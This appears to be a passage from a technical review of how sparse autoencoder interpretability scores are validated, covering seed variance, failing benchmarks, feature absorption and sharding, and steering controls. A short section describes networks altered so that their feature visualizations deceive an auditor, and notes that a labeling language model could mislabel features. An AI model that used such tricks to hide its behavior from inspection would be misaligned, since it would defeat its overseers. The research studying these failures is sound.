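A new SAE design also has to be trained, and training has a seed of its own. Chanin tested this with four variants of the Matryoshka design, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size together. The variants differed only in how many nested sizes each training step used. He trained each variant from three seeds, scored it repeatedly during training, and divided the variation in each score into three parts:

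| Score | Between variants | Between training seeds | Between checkpoints of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| Explanation score | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

In simulations with pure noise, the share of variation between variants exceeded 20 percent in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 scores exceeded 20 percent, and four of those measured reconstruction. Some of the variation between checkpoints is real improvement during training, so the table understates how well some scores separate the variants.

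For nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP with ten latents removed, each training seed produced a different winner. A researcher who trained each variant once would have picked a winner that depended mostly on the seed. Chanin points out that the count of nine is not evidence by itself, because picking winners at random would give three different winners 38 percent of the time, or for about 13 of the 34 scores. The table is better evidence. Different scores gave much more similar rankings when Chanin compared four SAEs that differed more in both design and sparsity. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 for those SAEs and 0.08 for the Matryoshka variants.

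Seeds matter partly because retraining an SAE changes its latents. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations and looked for each latent's direction in the other SAEs, counting a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more as a match. The average latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other SAEs. Many latents reappeared nearly every time, while a smaller group almost never did. The stable latents had higher detection scores, including 4.5 times as many perfect scores, so a high score is some evidence that a latent will reappear. The unstable latents occupied much the same part of activation space in each run, so the SAEs may be dividing up one region in different ways.

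### Two scores that fell during training

SCR starts with a classifier that has learned a shortcut. Suppose it learns to recognize professors from texts in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, so it can succeed by detecting gender. The test removes the N latents most associated with gender and measures the classifier's accuracy on balanced texts:

SCR = (A_removed − A_biased) / (A_best − A_biased)

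A_biased is the accuracy before the removal, A_removed is the accuracy after it, and A_best is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced texts. If these are 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95, the score is 0.5.

TPP uses a separate classifier for each of several professions. It removes the N latents that matter most to one classifier, and the score is that classifier's loss of accuracy minus the average loss in the others. If removing the nurse classifier's top latents lowers its accuracy by 0.20 and the others' by 0.05 on average, the score is 0.15.

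Chanin tracked SCR and TPP while four SAEs trained on 1.5 billion tokens. With 50 or more latents removed, both scores fell during training in all four SAEs. With ten removed, the standard setting for SCR, SCR fell in the two BatchTopK SAEs, while TPP rose in all four. A falling score may be accurate, because longer training could damage an SAE in ways that reconstruction error doesn't reveal. Checking this requires knowing the SAE's true quality.

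Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on artificial activations with known features, and measured how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones. The table gives the rank correlation between this match and each score, for tasks based on features that the SAEs had the capacity to learn.

| Latents removed | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

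SCR with ten latents removed did reasonably well here, about as well as some versions of sparse probing, which ranged from 0.48 to 0.87. But it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents removed, better SAEs tended to score worse. TPP had no relationship with SAE quality at its standard setting of ten latents. Its correlation with quality was higher, at 0.42, on a control task about features that the SAEs had no room to learn. TPP therefore seems to respond to something other than how well an SAE recovers features.

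Chanin does not establish why the scores fail. A good SAE may represent gender with only a few latents, so a test that removes 50 or 500 would also remove latents that the classifier needs. A worse SAE would spread gender over many latents, so the test would remove fewer useful ones. This would explain why SCR penalizes good SAEs when N is large, but not why TPP fails when N is ten.

Chanin recommends dropping both scores, but researchers continue to use them. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) treats a higher SCR as the sign of a better SAE, and *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) includes both scores in its evaluation. Chanin's audit also weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, which *SAEBench* reported to be much better than other designs at keeping concepts separate. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that Matryoshka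 SAEs still do better on other measurements, including a disentanglement score that passed the audit. It recommends keeping the individual measurements, with their uncertainty, but not treating the suite's ranking as fully validated.

### A repeatable score that nobody could validate

The explanation score did well in the tests Chanin could apply. It rose throughout training and had little noise, so a difference of more than 0.016 between two SAEs is probably real. But because he could not check the score against the known features in his artificial data, the audit does not show that the SAE with the higher score has better features.

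However well the explanation score repeats, it can't support a claim about the directions that latents write. In one control experiment, Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder directions, so that each latent fired on the same inputs as before but wrote the wrong direction. The explanation score was 0.790 both before and after. Sparse probing and sae-probes scores also hardly changed, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. An SAE with random weights and about the same number of active latents still had an explanation score of 0.69.

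### What to report

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that any paper with auto-interpretability scores should state five things:

1. the corpus, with its size and the kind of text it contains
2. how many activating passages the explainer received, and how the researchers chose them
3. the number of independent draws
4. the name and version of the explainer
5. at least one measure of stability, such as the ICC or the overlap between top-ranked latents

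They also suggest a minimum standard of an ICC of at least 0.5 and an overlap of at least twice chance. The overlap threshold is low, since detection in Pythia passed it across draws even though two top-ten lists shared less than one latent on average. For choosing individual latents, the number that two lists share is easier to interpret than a multiple of chance.

The list omits the judge, which van der Ben and colleagues did not vary. *From Input to Output* (2026) gives an idea of how much the judge can matter. Two language models judged explanations of the same 250 latents, and they agreed on whether an explanation passed in 87 percent of cases for one score and 80 percent for another. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since two judges that each passed a random 80 percent of explanations would agree 68 percent of the time. A paper should therefore name the judge and its version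 as well as the explainer.

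## How a score can rise while the feature gets no better

Even an almost perfectly repeatable score can rise without any latent becoming a better match for a feature. Someone may manipulate it. Researchers may also tune a training method or a benchmark towards it in good faith, or report only the latents, thresholds and texts that give a high value.

The evidence is strongest for tuning, because experiments with known features show scores improving while the latents get worse. For selective reporting, published work shows which choices can raise a score, but not how often researchers make them for that reason. The evidence on deliberate gaming comes from researchers who altered networks to show that gaming was possible.

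### Lower error from the wrong latents

The most direct way to raise a score is to train for it, as Leavitt and Morcos did with the selectivity index. SAEs are trained to reduce reconstruction error while keeping few latents active, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Sparse but Wrong* that this training can lead them away from the true features. Their artificial data had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with about 11 present at once. An SAE that averaged 11 active latents learned the true features. One with only 5 learned mixtures of features, but its mean squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of a correct SAE that they built from the true features and also limited to 5 active latents.

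For example, suppose features A and B are at right angles, each has strength 1 when present, and the SAE can use only one latent at a time. When B appears, A is also there 80 percent of the time. With one latent each for A and B, the SAE reconstructs B alone perfectly but misses one of the two when they appear together, for a squared error of 1. Its average error on inputs with B is 0.8. If the B latent instead points halfway between A and B, the SAE reconstructs the pair perfectly and has a squared error of 0.5 when B appears alone. The average error drops to 0.1, but the SAE no longer has a latent for B.

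More careful training doesn't help. In a smaller experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution but allowed it slightly too few active latents, and training moved it away from that solution. Features that rarely appear together are also a problem, because the SAE mixes them with a negative sign. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

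Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active latents. When that number is too low, a correct SAE would score worse on such a plot than one with mixed latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe that most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents, but this is hard to confirm because nobody knows the right number for a language model.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found another way an SAE can reach low error. They tested five SAE designs on the kind of artificial activations that Chanin later used in his audit. One design, matching pursuit, picks the latent that fits the activations best, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what is left. It had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, so that they interfered more,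 matching pursuit explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. It seems to have used accidental overlaps between directions to fit the data. Matryoshka SAEs had poor reconstruction but recovered the features best.

### Feature absorption

Training for sparsity also causes absorption, as when a mathematics latent stays silent on algebra because a more specific latent fires instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, showed that this happens when one feature always comes with another. The word "short", for example, always starts with S. Suppose its activation is s + w, where s is the direction for "starts with S" and w is the direction for "short", both of length one and at right angles. An SAE can represent this in two ways:

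| Method | Active latents | Sum of activations | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for s and one for w, each at strength 1 | 2 | 2 | Exact |
| One latent for (s + w)/√2, at strength √2 | 1 | 1.41 | Exact |

A penalty on either the number of active latents or the sum of their activations favors a solution in which the "short" latent absorbs part of the "starts with S" feature and the "starts with S" latent stays off.

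In a toy model, Chanin and colleagues made one feature present in 25 percent of inputs and a second in 5 percent, always together with the first. The SAE learned a latent for the first feature that fired only when the second was absent. At those rates, the latent misses a fifth of the inputs that contain the first feature, so its sensitivity is 80 percent, but its positive predictive value is 100 percent. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly.

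The researchers found the same pattern in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 looked like a detector for tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". Latent 1085 fired instead. Its direction had about a fifth of latent 6510's cosine similarity with the "starts with S" direction, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating latent 1085 made the model much less likely to answer that "short" starts with S. The ablation had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" part of the latent's direction. The model therefore still had the information, even though latent 6510 did not fire.

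To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens whose first letter a linear classifier could identify but on which the letter's usual latents did not activate. They counted absorption if one other latent pointed slightly towards the letter's direction and had a much larger ablation effect than any other. They chose the thresholds by inspecting the data. Every SAE they tested showed absorption, and wider and sparser SAEs showed more. They think their rate is an underestimate because it misses cases where several latents absorb the letter together. But first letters may be especially prone to absorption, because every token has a fixed first letter, while many broader concepts have less strict rules.

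### Feature sharding

In feature sharding, several latents write nearly the same direction in different contexts. Zhang and Wang give the example of an SAE with no general latent for color, only latents for color in particular kinds of sentence. If exactly one of them fires whenever color matters, the reconstruction and the number of active latents can be the same as with a single color latent. Sharding also uses more latents, so a training penalty on dead latents (those that never or almost never fire) may encourage it.

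Zhang and Wang's main case comes from a TopK SAE for Pythia-160M. Latent 41902 fires on "the", and latent 46571 fires on possessives such as "whose". In one sample, the two latents fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. The cosine similarity was 0.21 between their encoder directions and 0.74 between their decoder directions. Zhang and Wang then added each decoder direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts, at positions where neither latent was active. Both additions raised the logit of "aim", by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and their effects had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

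The two latents clearly have related effects in this test, but the test covered only one target word in one family of prompts. With a cosine of 0.74, their directions are about 42 degrees apart, so they are similar but not duplicates. "The" and "whose" both introduce nouns, and an SAE might reasonably represent them separately. Chanin and colleagues consider a comparable split, between capital and lower-case L, mostly harmless because both latents are easy to find. A split is more misleading when a researcher finds one latent and mistakes it for the whole concept.

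It is unclear how common sharding is. Zhang and Wang found that 21.5 percent of latent pairs with similar decoder directions fired at largely separate positions. Sharding would produce such pairs, but the count doesn't show that the two latents in each pair have the same effect on the model.

The next table shows what one would expect from each problem, compared with a dictionary that has one complete latent for the general concept.

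| Score | Absorption | Sharding |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | No change | No change |
| Active latents per input | Falls | No change |
| Dead latents | No change | Can fall |
| Positive predictive value | Stays high | Stays high |
| Auto-interpretability score | Little change | Can stay high |
| Sensitivity to the general concept | Falls | Low for each latent |

The auto-interpretability score can stay high because the judge would notice an exception such as "short" only if it appeared among the non-firing passages.

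### Combining several cheap scores

Testing explanations is expensive, so researchers often track an SAE's reconstruction error, number of active latents and share of dead latents during training instead. Zhang and Wang combined these three numbers into one score and compared it with their ranking test of explanations. The rank correlation was 0.71 for the most dominant quarter of latents, but only 0.36 for latents overall. Only one or two of the ten best configurations by the combined score were also among the ten best by the ranking test. The combined score is therefore a reasonable rough guide to the dominant latents, but a poor way to choose the best SAE.

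One of its parts, the share of dead latents, also depends on how much text the researcher uses. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 has an 89 percent chance of never firing in a sample of 12,000 tokens, and so being counted as dead, but only a 30 percent chance in a sample of 122,000. The share can therefore fall just because the sample is larger. Zhang and Wang used samples of about these two sizes for different analyses.

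### A benchmark fitted to another benchmark

Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, wanted a score for SAEs that needs no language model as a judge. They had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories, such as one about an extremely powerful computer and one about a useless device. If V₁ and V₂ are a latent's average activations on the two stories, the score for a pair is built from

C = largest value of |V₁ − V₂| over all latents

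I = largest value of |(V₁ + V₂) − its average over all pairs|

score = C + I − αS

C is high if some latent responds very differently to the two stories, and I is high if some latent responds unusually strongly or weakly to the subject. S is a sparsity term that apparently grows with the number of active latents, and α sets its weight.

Gulko and colleagues searched for the α that best reproduced the interpretability scores in *SAEBench*. They measured agreement by rank correlation and by the share of SAE pairs that both benchmarks ranked in the same order, which would be 50 percent by chance.

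| Formula | Pairs in the same order | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| C + I | 70.1% | 0.55 |
| C + I − S | 75.5% | 0.68 |
| C + I − 0.25S | 77.3% | 0.71 |

They tuned α on the same 48 SAEs they used to report the agreement, and they describe no separate set for checking it. Their other 45 SAEs had no public *SAEBench* scores. The 48 SAEs form 1,128 pairs, and changing α from 1 to 0.25 put only about 20 more pairs in the right order. Overfitting is probably a minor problem because they tuned only one weight.

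The choice of target matters more. Gulko and colleagues call the *SAEBench* scores "ground truth", but these are apparently the explanation scores that Chanin could not check against known features. If the explanation score rates sparse SAEs higher for a bad reason, fitting α to it gives CE-Bench the same bias. An SAE can then score higher by activating fewer latents, even if C and I don't improve. Too few active latents led to mixed latents in *Sparse but Wrong*, and sparser SAEs also showed more absorption.

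Gulko and colleagues also justified taking the largest value over latents partly by its agreement with *SAEBench*. Averaging over latents put only 70.9 percent of pairs in the same order as *SAEBench*. But when the largest value is used, a single latent determines C for each pair of stories and a single latent determines I, so the rest of the dictionary could get worse without changing either score. The paper reports these choices openly and recommends CE-Bench as a quick filter to use alongside other scores. However, agreement between two benchmarks is weak evidence for either one when researchers have fitted one to the other.

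### Which latents and tests enter the result

A reported score can also rise because researchers usually exclude dead latents. They do this because nobody can explain a latent that never fires. As Zhang and Wang note, *SAEBench* samples only live latents for its explanation score. Suppose 8,000 latents score 0.9 and another 2,000 score 0.5, for an average of 0.82. If further training makes the weaker 2,000 stop firing, the average over live latents rises to 0.90, although none of the remaining latents has improved. The number of excluded latents can be large. An Anthropic SAE with 34 million latents had only about 12 million live ones.

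Showing only top examples also leaves out exceptions, such as "short" for latent 6510. Long explanations can raise a score by listing several unrelated triggers, so Zhang and Wang limited explanations to 15 words.

Researchers can also get a better result by choosing among test settings. On four similar Matryoshka SAEs, Chanin found that a probing test tended to rank the SAEs in opposite orders when it used one latent and when it used ten, with a correlation of −0.4 between the two. SCR and TPP also ranked SAEs differently depending on how many latents the test removed. Suppose a new SAE is no better than an old one, and each has an even chance of winning at each of five independent settings. The new SAE then has a 97 percent chance of winning at least once. Results at real settings are related, so the chance would be lower, but a researcher who picks the setting after seeing the results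 can still easily find a favorable one.

Researchers can also raise a score in the same way through their choice of corpus, since van der Ben and colleagues found that rankings of latents changed greatly between corpora. A larger dictionary can raise any score that uses the best-matching latent, because it contains more candidates. Researchers can make these choices in good faith, sincerely preferring the setting in which their method seems to work.

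### Altered feature visualizations

The clearest demonstrations of deliberate manipulation involve pictures. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) modified an image classifier so that its units responded normally to photographs but differently to the synthetic images that activation maximization produces. They could make these visualizations show arbitrary pictures, including the *Mona Lisa*, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. With another method, they made the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer of a second network look nearly identical without changing its accuracy.

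*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) reports a similar experiment. At its most successful setting, the visualization's similarity to a chosen target image rose from 0.64 to 0.75, while the network's accuracy fell from 71.9 to 71.4 percent. Some other settings ruined the network, reducing its accuracy to as little as 0.6 percent.

Geirhos and colleagues imagined a company that uses such a trick to hide part of a model's behavior from an auditor, but said this scenario "may rarely be plausible" and presented their work as a proof of concept. A language model that labels features could in principle mislabel them too.

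Geirhos and colleagues also tested ordinary networks and found that they process visualizations largely along different paths from natural images. A visualization may therefore be a poor guide to how a unit responds to photographs, even when nobody has manipulated the network.

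## Checks that should accompany a score

A score can rise without the latent improving, so a claim about a latent needs evidence that would look different if the claim were false. The table lists such evidence for the five claims that researchers often support with only a single number.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The unit fires on X | Sensitivity on new inputs that contain X | The unit stays silent on many of them |
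| The unit fires only on X | Positive predictive value in ordinary data, over the full activation range, plus tests on near misses | Many firings, strong or weak, on inputs without X |
| Training produced it | The same score on a network with random weights | The random network has just as many high-scoring units |
| The model uses it | An intervention that has the effect the label predicts | Matched control interventions have the same effect |
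| This dictionary is better than that one | A validated score, with the same pipeline and several training seeds for both | The gap is no larger than the variation between seeds |

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and graded the evidence for claims like these. They consider a label weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples that fit it. Correct predictions on unseen examples are moderate evidence, and tests that include examples that almost fit the label, but don't, are stronger. For a claim about the model's own computation, even an intervention with the predicted effect is only moderate evidence, because the effect might have arisen in another way.

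Researchers often use one kind of evidence to support a different kind of claim. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examined ten hand-picked interpretability papers that made causal claims. None had a section on the assumptions behind those claims, and many presented scores such as monosemanticity as causal evidence. A second audit of 30 papers found a similar pattern, though its exact counts depended on the coding rules.

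### A latent for legal text

Suppose a latent has the explanation "legal text" and a detection score of 0.90. The judge saw 100 random passages on which the latent fired and 100 on which it did not, and answered "yes" whenever a passage was legal. It was right about 82 of the first group and 98 of the second. If the latent fires on 1 percent of ordinary passages, we would expect these counts in a sample of 100,000:

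| | Latent fires | Latent silent |
|---|---|---|
| Legal passages | 820 | 1,980 |
| Other passages | 180 | 97,020 |

The positive predictive value is 82 percent, but the sensitivity is only 820/2,800, or 29 percent. The sensitivity is also very uncertain, because the estimate of 1,980 false negatives comes from just two passages in the test. Two out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of 0.2 to 7 percent, which puts the sensitivity between about 11 and 77 percent.

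A better test starts from the concept. The researcher collects 500 legal passages from ordinary text, without looking at the latent, and finds that the latent fires on 150 of them. The sample contains 160 contracts, and the latent fires on 140 of those. Changing the label to "contracts" raises the sensitivity from 30 to 88 percent and lowers the positive predictive value from 82 to about 77 percent. The researcher has to test the new label on a new sample, because it was chosen to fit this one.

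The next check covers the full activation range. Suppose contracts make up all of the strongest tenth of firings, 92 percent of the next four tenths and 60 percent of the weaker half. A threshold that excludes the weaker half raises the positive predictive value to 94 percent but lowers the sensitivity to 53 percent. Whether the latent detects contracts therefore depends on the threshold.

For the random baseline, suppose 12 percent of the trained model's latents score at least 0.9, compared with 8 percent of the latents from a copy with random weights, a ratio of only 3 to 2. If we count only latents that fire on many different tokens, as this one does, the shares might be 6 and 0.5 percent, a ratio of 12 to 1.

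The score will probably fall on fresh data. Suppose that true scores average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and that each measurement, including a new explanation, adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.06. True differences then make up 64 percent of the variance, and the expected score on a second measurement is

0.75 + 0.64 × (0.90 − 0.75) = 0.85

The researcher should also retrain the SAE with several seeds to check whether the latent reappears, and publish the pipeline details that van der Ben and colleagues ask for.

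### Changing one thing in the input

The weaker firings in this example might come from technical standards, which use "shall" as often as contracts do. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) notes that common ways of choosing and validating latents do not generally separate abstract features from ones tied to particular tokens. One way to separate them is to rewrite a contract in plain English, or a recipe in the style of a contract, and see whether the latent responds to the content or the vocabulary.

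Klotz and colleagues built a test of this kind for images, using an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. In 2,933 pairs of bird pictures, the edit changed a feature, such as the breast pattern from solid to spotted. In 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes, it removed all objects of one kind. For each attribute, they took the group of latents from their matching score and counted it as active if any latent in it fired.

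The response to an edit is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off, and 0 if nothing changes. The score is

score = (average response for the added attribute) − (average response for the removed attribute)

Suppose that in 100 pairs where a solid breast becomes spotted, the "spotted" latents switch on in 40 pairs and off in 5, an average change of 0.35 per pair. The "solid" latents switch on in 10 and off in 30, an average change of −0.20. The score is the first average minus the second, or 0.55. It would be near zero if the latents responded only to something that tends to accompany spots, such as the species of bird. Removing the ball from a tennis photograph could show whether the latent that matched "sports ball" responds to the ball or to tennis.

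Larger dictionaries tended to match the labels better but respond worse to the edits. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's representations of birds, matching improved up to 2,048 latents, while the response peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. For everyday scenes, matching leveled off at around 512 to 1,024 latents, after which the response declined for three of the four designs. This may be because larger dictionaries contain more latents that match the labels by detecting some accompanying detail, which the edit leaves in place.

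The pattern has exceptions. In everyday scenes, the response of Matryoshka SAEs improved up to 2,048 latents, and the decline was milder for SAEs trained on DINOv2. On birds, matching and response rose and fell together for two of the designs. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

People checked a sample of the bird pairs that had passed the automatic check and rejected about 11 percent of them. For everyday scenes, they inspected every pair in the final set. Latents for attributes that the edit should not have changed also switched in 21 percent of cases for birds and 12 percent for everyday scenes. The signed average partly protects against this, because switches in opposite directions cancel.

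Because this test changes only the picture, it can show that spots make a latent fire, but not that the network uses the latent.

### Interventions and their controls

To test whether the model uses the contracts latent, the researcher has to change its activation. The simplest way is to change the latent's value in the SAE and put the SAE's output back into the model. But the SAE doesn't reconstruct activations perfectly, so this also removes whatever the SAE missed. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the error and adding only the difference:

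x′ = x + W_dec(z′ − z)

Here x is the original activation, z is the list of latent values, and z′ is the edited list. If z′ equals z, the edit changes nothing in the model.

Suppose the researcher raises the latent while the model continues neutral prompts, and a judge who doesn't know which continuations are which picks out those that read like contracts. Invented results might look like this:

| Change to the activations | Continuations that read like contracts |
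|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 50 random directions of the same length, on average | 2% |
| Directions that change the output equally on unrelated prompts | 4% |
| Latents for other kinds of formal text | 9% |
| The contracts latent | 30% |

The last control is the most demanding because it rules out the possibility that any push towards formal writing produces contracts. The others rule out a general disturbance as the cause. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used three sets of control directions: one matched for length, one matched for effect on unrelated prompts, and one built from examples with shuffled labels. The real directions moved behavior the intended way by 0.124 on average, while all three controls stayed near zero.

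One random direction is not enough as a control, because it may itself have an effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction shifted the outcome by −6.6 and −7.8 percentage points at two strengths. The directions under study had much larger effects, but whether a weaker effect stood out could have depended on which random direction was used for comparison. A positive control is also useful. *Represented but misread* (2026) steered along the direction in which the model's own answers vary, since a test that shows no effect there would be unlikely to show one anywhere else.

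Steering at only one strength can also mislead. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes a latent in a small Qwen model. The latent's top examples suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", and without steering, 87.5 percent of the model's answers to identity questions contained a disclaimer. Steering the latent upward made the disclaimers disappear. At an intermediate strength the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. Steering a comparable latent in a Gemma model switched its answers more cleanly, to a collective "we".

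Three latents could each be suppressed alone without harming recipes or car instructions, but suppressing all three together filled some of these texts with placeholders. This happened in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations equally. Testing one latent at a time would have missed this effect.

### Scoring what a latent does

The intervention score that Paulo and colleagues proposed measures whether an explanation describes a latent's effect on the output. They showed a language model which next words became more likely when they raised the latent, and had it write an explanation, E. They then generated short continuations of other prompts with and without the intervention, and asked how probable a second model found E after reading each text:

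score = average of log p(E | text with the intervention) − average of log p(E | ordinary text)

If the explanation is "reputation" and the intervention makes it ten times as probable, the score is log 10, or about 2.3.

A very strong intervention could get a high score just by making the model repeat a single word. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjusted each latent's strength until it changed the model's next-word probabilities by a fixed amount, measured by KL divergence. Trained latents scored higher than latents from a random SAE, and real explanations scored higher than explanations shuffled between latents.

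The slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores involves two explanations of each latent, one based on its inputs and the other on its effects. The continuations had at most eight tokens, so the test would miss effects that develop over longer text.

### Do readable latents steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025; ICLR 2026), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared the two qualities across whole dictionaries. They studied 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, spanning three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured each SAE's interpretability by averaging its *SAEBench* explanation score over 100 latents.

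That score uses 14 passages per latent, ten of them random. A judge that always answers "does not fire" would get about 10/14, or 0.71, which is close to the 0.69 that Chanin measured for an SAE with random weights. The score can therefore distinguish between useful SAEs only in the range above about 0.7.

For steering, they raised the same 100 latents while the model followed ten instructions. They chose the best of six strengths on five instructions and measured the result on the other five. A judge rated each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F), and the steering score was the harmonic mean:

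steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is 0 if any rating is 0, so a latent gets no credit for producing the concept in gibberish.

The SAEs' interpretability and steering scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.298, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Kendall correlation is the share of pairs that two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The SAE with the more interpretable latents was therefore also better for steering in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and slightly negative among those with about 520 or 820 active latents, although each of these groups had only 15 SAEs.

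Most latents barely steered the models. The average steering score was between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2, depending on the model. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, had already distinguished latents that track the input from latents that affect the output, and argued that steering works with the second kind. Wang and colleagues proposed a new way to pick them, by amplifying each latent on a neutral prompt and measuring how much the model's confidence in its most likely next word changed. Choosing the latents with the largest changes raised the average steering scores to between 0.29 and 0.40. They kept the best-performing subset for each SAE, which may have inflated these figures somewhat.

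After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and the percentage gain in steering score was −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. This shows that interpretability does not predict how much an SAE benefits from selection, but it could still be related to how well the selected latents steer. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.10 to 0.30 and a more interpretable SAE's score from 0.20 to 0.40. The more interpretable SAE steers better both before and after selection, but its gain is only 100 percent, compared with 200 percent for the other.

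### What steering cannot show

Steering can also put the model in a state that no ordinary text produces. If the contracts latent never exceeds 12 in ordinary text and the researcher sets it to 60, the result shows what the model does at 60 and may not hold at ordinary values. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions move activations away from their normal distribution, as does replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction.

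This can happen even when each coordinate of the new activation is within its usual range. Suppose ordinary activations fill a disc of radius 1. If a researcher takes the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its center.

An intervention that pushes a model's internal state outside its normal range is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. It is misleading if the new state activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, because the intervention may then produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and they could switch the pathways off to see which successful interventions depended on them.

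In a task where the model had to choose between "he" and "she", distance from ordinary activations did not reveal which interventions succeeded through a planted pathway. Those interventions tended to be closer to ordinary activations than the other successful ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its interventions stayed within the natural variation of activations, which is good evidence against a general disruption but can't rule out a hidden pathway.

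Hidden pathways may be rare in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on later neurons being outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30 percent on a grammar task, but only for a method that searches for an effective direction while avoiding the most obvious ones. These figures could be too low, because Liu and Chen's test is much less reliable when each neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is unusual.

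### Predictions that could fail

An intervention is most informative when the researcher has said beforehand which result would prove the label wrong. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too much on intuition and appealing pictures, and too little on hypotheses that experiments could refute. They showed how to strengthen a hypothesis about selective neurons step by step. The last column applies the same steps to the contracts latent.

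| Hypothesis | About selective neurons | About the contracts latent |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | They are the foundation of how networks function | It represents contracts |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, such neurons will exist | If the model understands contracts, some latent will fire on them |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, removing them will lower accuracy | Removing it will worsen predictions on contracts |
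| Strong | The loss will grow with selectivity, on inputs with the feature; if networks rely more on combinations of neurons, removing those will do more harm | Removing it will do more harm on contracts than removing equally active latents, and little harm on technical standards; if other latents share its role, removing them all will do more harm |

No experiment could refute the first version, because "foundation" and "represents" are too vague. The second predicts only that something exists, and it might also exist in a random network. The strong version specifies the inputs on which the model should do worse, and includes a rival explanation, such as redundancy, with its own prediction.

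*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* similarly requires, for its strongest kind of claim, that an account of a feature predict results it was not fitted to. Leavitt and Morcos also recommend testing whether explanations help people. They cite experiments in which heat maps of the image regions supposedly behind a network's decision gave people little or no help in predicting what the network would do. Researchers could test a latent's label the same way, by asking people to predict the effect of steering before they see it. Anthropic's label "unsafe and risky code" would probably have failed this test, because steering with that latent made the model decline more often.

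### When a cheap score is enough

The main objection to all these checks is the time and money they take. Wang and colleagues needed 8 to 12 minutes per SAE for the interpretability score, but 15 to 23 hours on two graphics processors to steer 100 latents, plus about $5 for the judge. At 15 hours per hundred, steering a million latents would take the same machine 17 years. Paulo and colleagues estimated that their cheapest score, which compares embeddings of explanations and passages, would cost about $50 for 100,000 latents.

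A claim about ten latents requires validating only those ten, even if the dictionary has a million. A score that is quick to compute is enough for choosing which latents to examine, as long as the later checks use new data. Suppose a dictionary has 100,000 latents, 50 of which the model uses for some concept. A score that catches 80 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest gives a list of about 1,040 latents, including 40 that the model uses for the concept. Steering every latent on the list would take about 156 hours, compared with 15,000 for the whole dictionary.

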